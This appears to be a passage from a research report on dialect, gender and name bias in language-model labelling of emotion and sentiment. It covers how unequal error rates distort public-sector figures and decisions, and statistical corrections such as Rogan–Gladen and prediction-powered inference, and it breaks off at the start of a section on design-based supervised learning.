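In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested software that scores call-centre workers. All three work at Observe.AI, a company that makes such software. They had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions about 3,000 real call transcripts, such as whether the worker had acknowledged the customer's concern. Then they changed details that should not affect the answers, including the worker's name, religion, past scores and level of politeness.

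Averaged over all these changes, the flip rate ranged from 5.4% for the most stable model to 13.0% for the least stable. Changing a name to suggest another ethnicity altered about 6% of answers on average. Adding linguistic cues to the name, such as a few words of Spanish, raised this to nearly 10%. Information about the worker's past performance had the largest effects, altering up to 16.4% of answers.

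These rates count every changed answer, including those that would have changed on a rerun, so they overstate the effect of the cue. They also don't show the direction of the changes. A rate of 6% could mean that workers with Indian names lose points, gain them, or do both equally often. Even so, random changes matter more here than in a consultation, because they don't average out for the individual worker. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues note that such scores affect pay and promotion, so a worker could lose a bonus because of a random change in the model's answer.

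Young and Matthews separated random variation in models' responses from consistent differences in one direction. They collected 58,080 responses from 17 models in 24 configurations, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. The models rated each patient's pain and decided whether to offer an opioid. The researchers either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them with a name, then compared the responses for every other group with those for White men.

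None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the whole study. On the 50 clinician-written cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points out of 10. Changing the patient's identity altered an answer a median of only half a percentage point more often than rerunning the same prompt. Six differences remained significant under a less strict correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

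The evidence of equal treatment is strong for pain ratings but weaker for opioid recommendations. In the first part of the study, which tested four models on six cases, the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in strong-opioid recommendations. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patients received the high dose in 6% of one model's responses and 93% of another's.

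### Judging the same message in two dialects

Names are a thin cue, and many writers reveal their background through the way they write. Linguists have studied reactions to speech since the 1960s with the matched-guise technique, in which one person records the same passage in two languages or dialects and listeners, who think they are hearing two people, judge each speaker's character. Hofmann and colleagues adapted it for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They inserted a tweet in AAE, or a standard English version with the same meaning, into a sentence such as "A person who says this is…" and measured how likely the model was to continue with each of a list of adjectives:

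association = log [P(adjective | AAE version) / P(adjective | standard version)]

A positive value means the model links the adjective more strongly with AAE. Hofmann and colleagues found that most models associated AAE with adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. When the prompt named the speaker's race instead, the associations were much more favourable. Developers had apparently trained the models not to express racism openly, but the negative associations with dialect remained.

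Most later work has followed Hofmann and colleagues in measuring how models judge a writer's character. Bias in these judgments doesn't necessarily mean errors in emotion labels, because a model could judge a writer to be uneducated and still label the writer's anger correctly. The clearest matched-guise result for an emotion is still Törnberg's finding that models rate the same sentence as angrier when it is written in AAE.

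#### German dialects

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with standard German translations. They presented each pair to ten models as the work of two writers and asked the models to assign adjectives to the writers. They scored the answers from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model always made the stereotypical choice. GPT-5 mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated". In a second task, which included matching the writers to jobs, it scored 0.91 for the same trait, so it nearly always matched the dialect writer with the job that needed less education.

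Of the six traits, only "temper" is close to an emotion. The models tended to associate the dialect writer with words such as "moody" and the standard German writer with words such as "calm". Misspelling doesn't explain most of the results, because the models were less biased against standard German with random errors added than against dialect.

The scores make the bias look stronger than it would be in a labelling system. The models had to assign each adjective to one writer or the other, and a text about the geography of a region contains almost no evidence of who is moody. A model that leans slightly but consistently towards the dialect writer will choose that writer every time and score 1.0. The score therefore measures how consistent the bias is, but not how differently the model would rate the writers if it judged each one separately.

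#### Side-by-side comparison

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) and their standard English equivalents from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, they scored the AAE versions as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and as more aggressive. The gap for "articulate" was between 0.59 and 0.69 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and most of the other gaps were smaller.

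The gaps were larger when the models received both versions side by side, by about 50% on average for DeepSeek-V3. Other versions of Llama showed bias in the same direction, but the side-by-side format did not consistently increase it. None of the traits is an emotion, although calmness and aggression are closely related to emotions.

This matters for institutions that put many comments into one prompt to save money, because a batch also lets the model compare writers with one another. Kondapally and colleagues did not test batches. The ministry could label a few hundred comments both one at a time and in batches, and check whether the gap between groups is wider in batches.

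Naming a writer's dialect doesn't soften bias the way naming race did in Hofmann and colleagues' study. In Kondapally and colleagues' side-by-side test, adding the dialect's name widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. In the German decision task, telling the models that a writer used a dialect usually produced more bias than showing them the dialect. Bui and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on racism and sexism and overlooked dialect. A ministry should therefore be wary of adding a note such as "this writer uses AAE" to improve the labels.

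#### Four kinds of English in housing

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, used Hofmann and colleagues' method to test whether models react to a speaker's identity or to the prestige of a dialect. They took 260 AAE tweets and their standard American English equivalents from an existing collection, and added versions in standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. They measured how strongly ten models associated each version with adjectives that a landlord, neighbour or roommate might use. AAE and Pidgin generally attracted more negative adjectives than standard American English, while standard Nigerian English attracted fewer. Both Nigerian varieties suggest the same nationality, so prejudice against Nigerians can't fully explain the results.

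Some individual effects were large. In the neighbour scenario, writing in Pidgin more than doubled the probability of "foreign". But Abdullah and Orji also measured how much the probabilities moved when they changed something trivial, such as whether the person liked red or blue. On average, the dialect effects were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as the effects of these trivial changes. Pidgin also raised the models' probabilities of "loud" and "quiet" by similar amounts, which is hard to interpret as a stereotype.

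Another difficulty is that a language model wrote the Nigerian English versions, although two native speakers checked them. Abdullah and Orji also acknowledge that they measured word probabilities rather than decisions. Their results give a reason to test housing software but can't show how often such software would reject a tenant.

### Reducing bias by prompt or by fine-tuning

Herbert and colleagues tried the easiest remedy, telling Mistral 7B in its prompt to disregard any gender bias, but it made little difference. Adding two worked examples, identical except that one had a man and the other a woman, seemed to make the bias worse. The number of emotions with a significant gender gap rose from one to five. However, the examples also led the model to assign about 70% more labels, and larger counts make small gaps easier to detect, so the bias itself may have grown less than the rise from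 one to five suggests.

Other prompts have worked somewhat better. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues got modest improvements from fairness instructions. Kondapally and colleagues found that such instructions reduced dialect bias in most cases, sometimes by more than fine-tuning did, but the results varied with the wording and from run to run. An institution that relies on a fairness prompt therefore has to test that exact wording.

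Developers can fine-tune a model to give both versions of a text the same label. Herbert and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 100 captions, each in a male and a female version with identical emotion labels. Afterwards, no emotion showed a significant gender gap. This is weak evidence that the training reduced bias, because only one of 26 emotions had shown a significant gap before it, about as many as chance would produce.

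Kondapally and colleagues, who had a clearer bias to correct, trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the score that the untrained model had given its standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap narrowed for about half of the 12 traits and widened for others. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but its results section reports that the gaps for both grew. When the model compared tweets side by side, eight of the 12 gaps widened. The training may have changed how the model scores isolated tweets without removing the association between dialect and traits that appears in comparisons.

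Fine-tuning can also make a model's scores consistent but wrong. In this case, the training target for the AAE version was the model's own score for the standard English tweet. If that score was wrong, training would carry the error to the AAE version, and the gap between the two scores would still close.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study asked the models to judge.

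| Study | Cue to identity | What the model judged | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues | Gender of the person described | 26 labels such as anger, fear and happiness | Mostly emotions |
| Young and Matthews | Patient's stated race and sex, or name | Pain and opioid treatment | Physical feeling and decision |
| Mayilvaghanan and colleagues | Worker's name, religion or language, among others | Quality of a call | Job performance |
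| Bui and colleagues | German dialect, used or named | Six traits, and choices such as jobs | Character traits and decisions |
| Kondapally and colleagues | AAE, used or named | 12 traits | Character traits |
| Abdullah and Orji | AAE and two Nigerian varieties | Adjectives for tenants, neighbours and roommates | Mostly character traits |

The studies that found little or no bias gave the models relevant evidence. A case note that describes a broken thigh bone and a patient guarding the leg largely determines a pain rating, whoever the patient is. In Young and Matthews' second study, the clinical case explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in each model's ratings. The dialect studies often asked about traits for which the text offered no evidence, so the dialect was one of the few things that could influence the answer. If this explanation is right, the ministry should expect a writer's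 identity to matter least in openly furious comments and most in ambiguous ones. It can check this by reporting its test results separately for comments on which its readers agreed and those on which they disagreed.

The type of cue probably matters too. A developer can train a model to ignore a name, which is only one or two words, but dialect runs through the whole message, and the model has to process it to understand what the writer means. The call-centre results fit this explanation, since linguistic cues changed more answers than names alone. However, none of these studies compared names with dialect on the same emotional texts, so the relative size of the two effects for anger or fear is unknown.

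Differences in analysis explain some of the rest. Young and Matthews corrected for the number of tests and measured the noise floor. If they had reported only their 25 uncorrected results with p-values below 0.05, readers might have concluded that the models were biased. Their null result covers only one short prompt that required a structured answer. A tool that writes free-text notes or compares patients with one another could behave differently.

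### Passing the test and being accurate

A model that labels every comment calm will pass any counterfactual test, because its labels never change and its flip rate is therefore zero. But it misses all the anger in both groups. The tests in this section would detect this only if someone also compared the labels with reference labels. Herbert and colleagues, for example, deliberately compared the models' answers only with each other.

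A model can also pass a name test and still have very different error rates for different groups. Suppose a model ignores names but mislabels as angry 5% of calm comments in standard English and 25% of calm comments in AAE. Group A writes only in standard English, and half of group B's calm comments are in AAE. Swapping names would not change the model's output, but its false positive rate would be 5% for group A and 15% for group B, the same threefold gap as in this report's first example.

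A matched-guise test would catch that problem but could miss others. Classifiers missed more emotions in men's TalkLife posts, possibly because men express them less openly. Changing "he" to "she" leaves a reserved post just as reserved, so a gender-swap test can't detect an error that comes from how people write. Real comments also differ in subject, length and local references, which a good pair keeps the same.

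Testing with dialect pairs relies on the assumption that both versions should get the same label, but translation can change the emotion even in a well-made pair. An AAE phrase may be teasing, for example, while its nearest standard English equivalent sounds cold. If native speakers hear anger in one version but not in the other, a model that gives both the same label is wrong about one of them.

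The ministry will learn most by running both kinds of test on the same material. If its labelled sample shows a false positive rate ten percentage points higher for group B, staff could have native speakers rewrite group B's calm AAE comments in standard English, check that the tone is unchanged, and run the model on both versions. If the rewriting removes seven of the ten points, dialect probably explains most of the gap, and a model that handles AAE better should help. If it removes only one, staff should look at what group B writes about. If the pairs show no difference but the labelled sample shows a gap, the ministry should plan for the gap, because the labelled sample represents the comments it will count.

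## Working out what unequal error does to totals and decisions

An audit may tell the ministry that its model's false positive rate is ten percentage points higher for one group. How far the published figures will be off also depends on how common the emotion is and how much of it the model finds:

reported share = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

Prevalence × TPR is the share of all comments that the model correctly labels angry, and (1 − prevalence) × FPR is the share that are calm but that it labels angry. Most comments are usually calm, so even a modest FPR can add many false angry labels.

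### Two equally angry districts

Suppose a city asks residents of two districts about a new traffic scheme. Residents of district A write in standard English and residents of district B in AAE. In each district, 20% of the comments are angry, and the model finds 80% of those. The false positive rates for districts A and B are 25% and 60% with SpanEmo, which Dorn and colleagues found on tweets of roughly these two kinds, and about 6% and 18% with GPT-4o-mini, which their results imply.

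| | Truly angry | Anger found | False alarms | Reported as angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **District A, SpanEmo's rates** | 20% | 16% | 20% | 36% |
| **District B, SpanEmo's rates** | 20% | 16% | 48% | 64% |
| **District A, GPT-4o-mini's rates** | 20% | 16% | 5% | 21% |
| **District B, GPT-4o-mini's rates** | 20% | 16% | 14% | 30% |

Suppose the city posts police officers at public meetings in any district where more than half of the comments are labeled angry. With SpanEmo's rates, only B gets police, although the two districts are equally angry. With GPT-4o-mini's rates, neither district reaches 50%, but a 25% threshold would again send police only to B.

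Officials can also use the rule to calculate how high the FPR must be to cause this particular mistake. With 20% true anger and a TPR of 80%, the reported share passes 50% once the FPR exceeds 42.5%. If an audit finds that both districts' FPRs are well below 42.5%, the mistake is unlikely, even if the FPRs differ.

The example assumes that everyone in B writes in AAE, which exaggerates the gap for most real places. AAE-dense tweets made up less than 15% of Dorn and colleagues' full Los Angeles collection. If 30% of B's comments were in AAE and the rest in standard English, SpanEmo's overall FPR for B would be 35.5%, and B's reported anger would be 44%, still too high but below the threshold for sending police.

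Collecting more comments doesn't close such a gap. With 100 comments from each district and GPT-4o-mini's rates, the reported gap is about 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 22. A careful official would correctly say that the districts might not differ. With 10,000 comments from each, the interval narrows to between 8 and 11, and the official would be almost certain of a difference that doesn't exist.

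*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows the same effect with real labels on a different subject. A language model marked which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work, and Farahat used the labels to estimate how much more the remote jobs paid. Across 200 resampled datasets of the same size, the usual 95% confidence interval never contained the true figure.

### How equal error rates can also harm

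Equal error rates gave a correct comparison in this report's first example only because the two groups were equally angry. When groups differ, equal error rates shrink the difference:

reported gap = true gap × (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a housing department labels tenants' messages for distress, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% for everyone. On one estate 20% of the messages express distress, and on another 40% do. The department reports 32% and 44%, so a real gap of 20 points appears as 12. If the estates send equally many messages and the department divides £1 million between them in proportion to reported distress, the needier estate gets about £579,000. With correct labels it would get about £667,000.

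The needier estate loses money because the model has more distressed messages to miss there and more ordinary messages to mislabel as distressed on the other estate. The product would pass an audit that only compared error rates between groups, because the rates are identical, so the department would also have to check how large they are. If the FPR fell to 5% and the TPR rose to 95%, the reported shares would be 23% and 41%, and the needier estate would get about £641,000.

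### Rankings

Many institutions care less about exact shares than about which district ranks first. If error rates are equal across districts, the expected order stays the same as long as the TPR is higher than the FPR, but the gaps between measured shares shrink, so chance can more easily swap districts that are adjacent in the ranking. Unequal rates can reverse the expected order. If 30% of comments in district A and 25% in district B are angry, GPT-4o-mini's rates would give measured shares of 28.2% for A and 33.5% for B.

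In Dorn and colleagues' map of Los Angeles, the neighbourhoods with the highest predicted anger, such as View Park–Windsor Hills and Leimert Park, were among those with the largest African American populations. Predicted anger fell as the White share of the population rose, with a median correlation of −0.51. Real anger may explain part of this pattern, but a ranking of neighbourhoods would not show how much.

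Who is harmed by a false ranking depends on how the city uses it. If the city sends police to the districts ranked angriest, B is harmed by the error. If it gives those districts money for road repairs, B benefits and A, whose residents are actually angrier, loses its place. The city can't determine which residents the error will hurt from an audit that reports only that the model "overstates anger in B".

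### Trends

Measured anger can rise even when nobody has become angrier. Suppose true anger stays at 20% in both districts, but B's share of the comments grows from 20% to 50% because the city has made its form easier to find there. The citywide figure would rise from 22.7% to 25.6% with GPT-4o-mini's error rates, and from 42% to 50% with SpanEmo's. Separate figures for each district would not change, so the city should check those before it explains the rise.

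Separate figures can still hide a real change. Suppose the traffic scheme goes badly and true anger doubles to 40% in both districts. With SpanEmo's rates, reported anger rises from 36% to 47% in A, but only from 64% to 68% in B. The model was already labelling most of B's calm comments as angry, so few labels changed when their writers became angry. An official might conclude that people in B are always angry and that the scheme made little difference to them. The bias attribution factor would not reveal this because it leaves out false alarms.

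### Regression

Analysts often go beyond comparing shares and fit a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. The city might estimate how much angrier residents of B are than residents of A of the same age. In the simplest case, with one predictor and the model's label as the outcome, the result is:

estimated effect = true effect + Cov(group, error) / Var(group)

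The error is the model's label minus the correct one. The covariance, Cov, measures whether the error tends to be higher in one group, and the variance, Var, measures how much group membership varies in the data. When the group is coded 0 for A and 1 for B, the added term equals the average error in B minus the average error in A. With SpanEmo's rates, the model overstates anger by 44 points in B and 16 in A, so the estimated effect is 28 points when the true effect is zero.

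*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows that the estimate can be wrong even when the errors average to zero across the whole sample, because the term they add to the estimate depends only on the difference between the groups.

The same kind of error can exaggerate, hide or reverse a real difference. If B's residents are angrier than A's, extra false alarms in B make the difference look larger. If B's residents are ten points less angry, an extra ten points of error in B hides the difference, and an extra twenty makes B look angrier.

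#### High accuracy with a wrong estimate

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of whether a new antibiotic causes more adverse reactions than an older drug. Three imaginary annotators labelled 10,000 patient records, and the true effect was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Reactions missed, new drug | Reactions missed, older drug | Estimated effect |
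|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random** | 85.0% | 15% | 15% | 0.62 |
| **Mostly among new-drug patients** | 93.6% | 25% | 1% | 0.37 |
| **Mostly among older-drug patients** | 93.8% | 3% | 30% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator came closest to the truth, though only slightly. The other two were almost equally accurate but led to opposite mistakes, one making the drug look safer than it was and the other more dangerous. Yang and Wang chose these error rates, so the simulation shows how large the damage can be at a given accuracy but does not measure how often it happens.

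#### Labels used as predictors

An analyst may also use the label as a predictor, for example to ask whether people who write angry letters wait longer for a decision. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that some errors are harmless here. If a model scores everyone's anger one point too high, the estimated relationship between anger and waiting time stays the same, although the scores no longer mean what they appear to mean. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that other errors can bias an analysis even when more than 90% of the labels are correct.

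In Farahat's job postings, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than comparable on-site jobs when classified by the model's labels, but the corrected figure was about 15%. The usual check is to read the postings the model flagged and count the mistakes. It would have found almost none, because the false positive rate was below 1% everywhere. But the model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once, and the long postings were for better-paid jobs.

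When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared, so most of the bias came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many. This is one dataset, and Farahat also shows that false positives do more harm when errors are random and the labelled category is rare. The finding is still relevant to letters to a ministry. If a model catches anger in short, rude notes but misses it in long, formal letters, and the people who write long letters have waited longest, the ministry will underestimate how strongly anger is linked to delay. It wouldn't discover the problem by reading only the letters labelled angry.

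### When the answer depends on the model or the prompt

Models make different mistakes, so replacing one with another can change a conclusion even if both are about equally accurate. Yang and Wang tested this by having eight models relabel the texts from two published studies.

One was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American first- and second-graders. Human graders' scores for social studies essays had given an effect size of 0.44. The effect was positive and statistically significant with every model's scores, but it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The largest of these effects came from a model whose scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human graders', though another model had the highest correlation, 0.73. An agency therefore can't choose the safest model just by picking the one that agrees most with human graders.

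The other study found that Russian state television was more likely to mention Russian officials alongside good economic news than bad. Some models reproduced this result, but two of the eight reversed it. One of those two labeled half of the news items differently from a model that had reproduced the result. Crowd workers supplied the original labels, which may contain errors, so the comparison can't prove which model was right. But the models can't all be right, and a researcher who used only one would not have seen the conflict. Neither study involved emotion or sentiment, and deciding whether a news item credits an official may be harder than deciding whether a letter is angry.

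In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models which of two business plans was better, changing only how they asked.

- Rewording the question without changing its meaning moved the answers by up to 28 percentage points.
- Telling the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of the company's founder moved them by 85 points.
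- Among six models given the same question, one chose the first plan 15% of the time and another chose it every time.

These figures overstate how much a consultation total would change. They all come from a single pair of business plans, and results for a few borderline comments could vary just as much while the total over thousands barely changed. The role-play result is also not purely a measurement problem, since an activist and a founder might reasonably prefer different plans.

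Camuffo and colleagues' more important point is that the damage instability does depends on what it is related to. Random variation usually weakens an estimated effect, whereas variation tied to a predictor can push the estimate either way. An institution can create the second problem by accident. If each of the city's district offices writes its own prompt, differences between prompts show up in the labels as differences between districts, and no later analysis of the labels alone can separate the two. Using one model and one prompt for every district avoids this, although any bias in that model and prompt remains. Comparisons over time have the same problem if the city changes its prompt from one year to the next.

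### How institutions can amplify the error

The calculations so far have treated the set of comments as fixed. In practice, some people write in more often than others, the institution responds to what it reads, and its response may affect who writes next. The evidence for these links is uneven, and most of it comes from related uses of public feedback.

| Link | Documented or hypothetical |
|---|---|
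| People complain at different rates about similar conditions | Documented for restaurant complaints |
| An institution sends resources where residents' data point | Documented for road repairs, hypothetical for anger scores |
| The institution's response changes the next round of data | Hypothetical |

In Food Safety News (2019), Daniel Ho and Kristen Altenburger describe matching more than 77,000 restaurant health inspections in New York City to calls reporting food poisoning, and more than 13,000 in Seattle and King County to 152,000 Yelp reviews. Customers were more likely to complain about Asian restaurants than about others with the same inspection score. Ho and Altenburger think it unlikely that diners had noticed risks the inspectors missed, because diners see the dining room and most risks are in the kitchen.

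In *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement* (2019), Altenburger and Ho showed that a health department that used consumer data to choose where to inspect could disproportionately harm Asian restaurants. Even a perfectly accurate sentiment classifier would pass the customers' prejudice on to the department, and a biased one could add to it.

Uneven data can direct public resources, as it did with road repairs in Boston. The city released an app called StreetBump that used the sensors in residents' smartphones to detect potholes. Ho and Altenburger write that the city sent disproportionate resources to wealthier areas, where more people had smartphones. Hypothetically, a city could use residents' data in the same way by sending staff wherever its anger score was highest.

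The same is true of the final link, in which the response changes the data. Suppose districts A and B each send 500 comments a year, and 100 from each are angry. With GPT-4o-mini's rates, the city counts 104 angry comments from A and 152 from B. It opens an advice office in B, where staff encourage people to send comments, and the next year B sends 1,000, with the same 20% truly angry. The city now counts 304 angry comments from B, and B's share of the angry comments counted rises from 59% to 75%. If the city divides next year's budget by these counts, it will send still more to B, and A will have even less chance of being heard.

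Even with correct labels, B's share would have risen from 50% to 67%, because most of the growth came from counting comments instead of calculating the share that were angry. Classification error made the starting point unequal and then grew with the number of comments. The loop can also run the other way if police at public meetings discourage B's residents from writing at all.

### Whether a biased score has changed a decision

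A limited search of research, news reports and an incident database found no documented case in which an affect score shown to be biased changed an institution's decision. Several cases come close, but each lacks part of the evidence.

Affect scores reportedly influence pay in some British call centres. In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers in November 2025. Of those in telecoms and finance, 81.3% worked under constant voice recording, which typically included sentiment analysis. Union representatives said that sentiment-related measures could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. Some workers had seen their scores drop without explanation, and many representatives suspected that the software penalised certain accents or neurodiverse employees. Managers and suppliers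 typically replied that the software analyses only the technical content of a call. Nobody in this account had measured error rates by accent, so the bias is only suspected.

Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) reported that a Google tool, which scored text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), gave 0 to "I'm straight", −0.2 to "I'm gay" and −0.4 to "I'm homosexual". Google apologised and promised to correct the fault, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. These reports document a biased score but don't connect it to any decision.

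Chicago's public health department used a predictive model, though not a model of emotion, to schedule restaurant inspections. In *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021) examined how long it took to find critical violations and concluded that the model treated inspections unequally.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred. To prove one, an investigator would need the model's error rates for each group, the rule that turned scores into action, and a way to show that correct labels would have led to a different decision. Institutions have far better access to all three than outsiders do, but few publish even the error rates. In the two-district example, the city could use its measured error rates to correct the reported anger figures of 36% and 64%. It would find that the true figure was 20% in both districts and that its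 rule would have sent police to neither.

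## Correcting estimates with a human-labelled sample

To correct its figures of 36% and 64%, the city can solve the formula for the reported share the other way round. The result is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

corrected share = (observed share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The model would label a share of comments equal to the FPR as angry if none of them were angry, and a share equal to the TPR if all of them were. The correction calculates how far the observed share lies between those two rates. In the two-district example, the TPR is 80% in both districts, while the FPR is 25% in A and 60% in B, so the average FPR is 42.5%.

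| | Observed as angry | Corrected with each district's own FPR | Corrected with the pooled FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **District A** | 36% | (36 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 20% | (36 − 42.5) / (80 − 42.5) = −17% |
| **District B** | 64% | (64 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 20% | (64 − 42.5) / (80 − 42.5) = 57% |
| **Both, equal numbers of comments** | 50% | 20% | (50 − 42.5) / (80 − 42.5) = 20% |

Correcting each district's figure with its own error rates gives the right answer for both. Pooled rates widen the gap between them from 28 points to about 75, so the city would have done better not to correct its figures. An official might not notice the problem, because the pooled correction gets the citywide figure exactly right. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for epidemiologists, therefore uses pooled rates only where errors don't differ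 between groups.

The negative share suggests that the FPR is wrong for district A. With an FPR of 42.5%, the model should label about 42.5% of comments as angry even if nobody is angry, but it labelled only 36%. Rounding −17% up to zero would hide this problem. The 57% estimate for district B is just as far from the truth, yet it looks plausible.

### What the correction costs in precision

The city doesn't know its error rates exactly. It has to estimate them from a validation sample, meaning texts that staff draw at random from the comments they want to analyse and that people then label. Suppose the sample for district B includes 200 calm comments. Even if the city knew everything else perfectly, uncertainty about the FPR would give the corrected share a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of:

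(1 − true share) × √[FPR × (1 − FPR) / 200] / (TPR − FPR) = 0.80 × 0.035 / 0.20 = 0.14

The standard error is 14 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval around the corrected 20% runs from about −7% to 47%. The FPR itself is uncertain by only about 3.5 points, but the correction divides by 0.20, which multiplies every error by five. In district A, where the gap between the TPR and the FPR is 55 points, 200 calm comments give a standard error of about 4.5 points.

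*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same instability when the two rates are close together. Reducing district B's 14 points to 3 would take about 4,300 calm comments. Changing the model would require less labelling, since GPT-4o-mini's FPR of 18% would reduce the figure to 3.5 points with the original 200 comments. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the labelling between positive and negative texts to narrow the interval, but a random sample in district B is already close to the best division.

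In practice, small validation samples have also produced imprecise or impossible estimates. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is so large mainly because the study that measured the test's error rates included only 32 people without HIV. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction when checking whether language models had recommended items missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, an error rate was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero.

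Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that users of the method often treat the error rates as known. If the city did that, it would publish an interval of about 15% to 25% for district B, assuming 10,000 comments. An interval that accounted for uncertainty in the error rates would include almost every value that seemed plausible beforehand.

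### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates false alarms and misses separately. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) sets out a method that needs only the model's average error:

corrected share = model's share over all comments − average of (model's label − human label) in the validation sample

Each label is 1 for angry and 0 for calm. Suppose the model has labelled 64% of 10,000 comments from district B as angry.

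1. Staff draw another 250 comments at random, and readers label 50 of them angry.
2. The model labels the same 250 and calls 160 of them angry.
3. The model has overstated anger by 110 comments in 250, or 44 points.
4. Staff subtract 44 from 64, which leaves 20%.

This estimate doesn't involve dividing by a small number. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples it is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. But it would be simpler for the city to use the human labels alone. Its readers found 50 angry comments in a random sample of 250, which already gives an unbiased estimate of 20%. The model is only worth using if it makes that estimate more precise.

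A refinement called PPI++ lets the data decide how much to use the model:

corrected share = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share over all comments − model's share in the sample)

Suppose the model labels 64% of all comments as angry but only 62% of the sample. The sample probably has slightly too few angry comments, so the estimate should rise by some fraction of those two points. This fraction, λ, is close to 1 for a very accurate model and close to 0 for a useless one. Chen and colleagues' formulas give the following standard errors for the example, in percentage points, with 250 human-labelled comments in each district and 10,000 others.

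| | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | PPI++ with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **District A, SpanEmo's rates** | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| **District B, SpanEmo's rates** | 2.5 | 15.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| **District A, GPT-4o-mini's rates** | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| **District B, GPT-4o-mini's rates** | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

With SpanEmo's rates in district B, the model adds almost nothing, and the city would do about as well by just counting the 50 angry comments. With GPT-4o-mini's rates, PPI++ improves precision as much as labelling about 270 more comments in A and 100 more in B. So even after the correction removes the bias, the estimate for B is less precise because the model performs worse on B's comments. The city would need to label about 370 comments in B, instead of 250, to make the two estimates equally precise.

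The Rogan–Gladen correction is still useful when the city can't label new comments, because it can in principle reuse error rates from an earlier consultation, whereas prediction-powered inference needs human labels for a sample of the new comments. Reusing the rates is only safe if the model's error rates are the same on the new comments, and a new topic or a different mix of writers could change them.

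### Why the sample has to be random

Prediction-powered inference works because the model's average error in a random sample is the same as its average error across all the comments, apart from chance. Staff looking for mistakes might check only the comments that the model labelled angry, but that sample isn't random. In district B, three-quarters of those comments are calm, so the measured error is 75 percentage points. Subtracting that from the model's estimate of 64% gives −11%, which is impossible for a share of comments.

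Less obvious selection also causes bias. Staff might sample only the online comments because they are easier to copy, or drop comments on which the readers disagreed. The model may make more errors on the excluded comments, or err in a different direction. Refining the prompt on the validation sample also makes the correction wrong, because the model will then look more accurate on those comments than on the rest. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends holding back 20–30% of the labelled texts from all work on the prompt. The correction should use only those texts.

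A random sample can give some comments a higher chance of selection than others. To correct the figure for a group that wrote 300 of 10,000 comments, staff can draw 125 from the 300 and 125 from the other 9,700, provided that they record each comment's chance of selection and use it in the calculation. If they left it out, the small group would get half the weight in the citywide correction instead of 3%. SpanEmo overstated anger by 44 points for the small group and 16 for everyone else, so the city would subtract 30 points instead of 17 and report 7% anger when the true figure was 20%.

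### Design-based supervised learning

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced a method built around these known chances, called design-based supervised learning (DSL). It works as follows.

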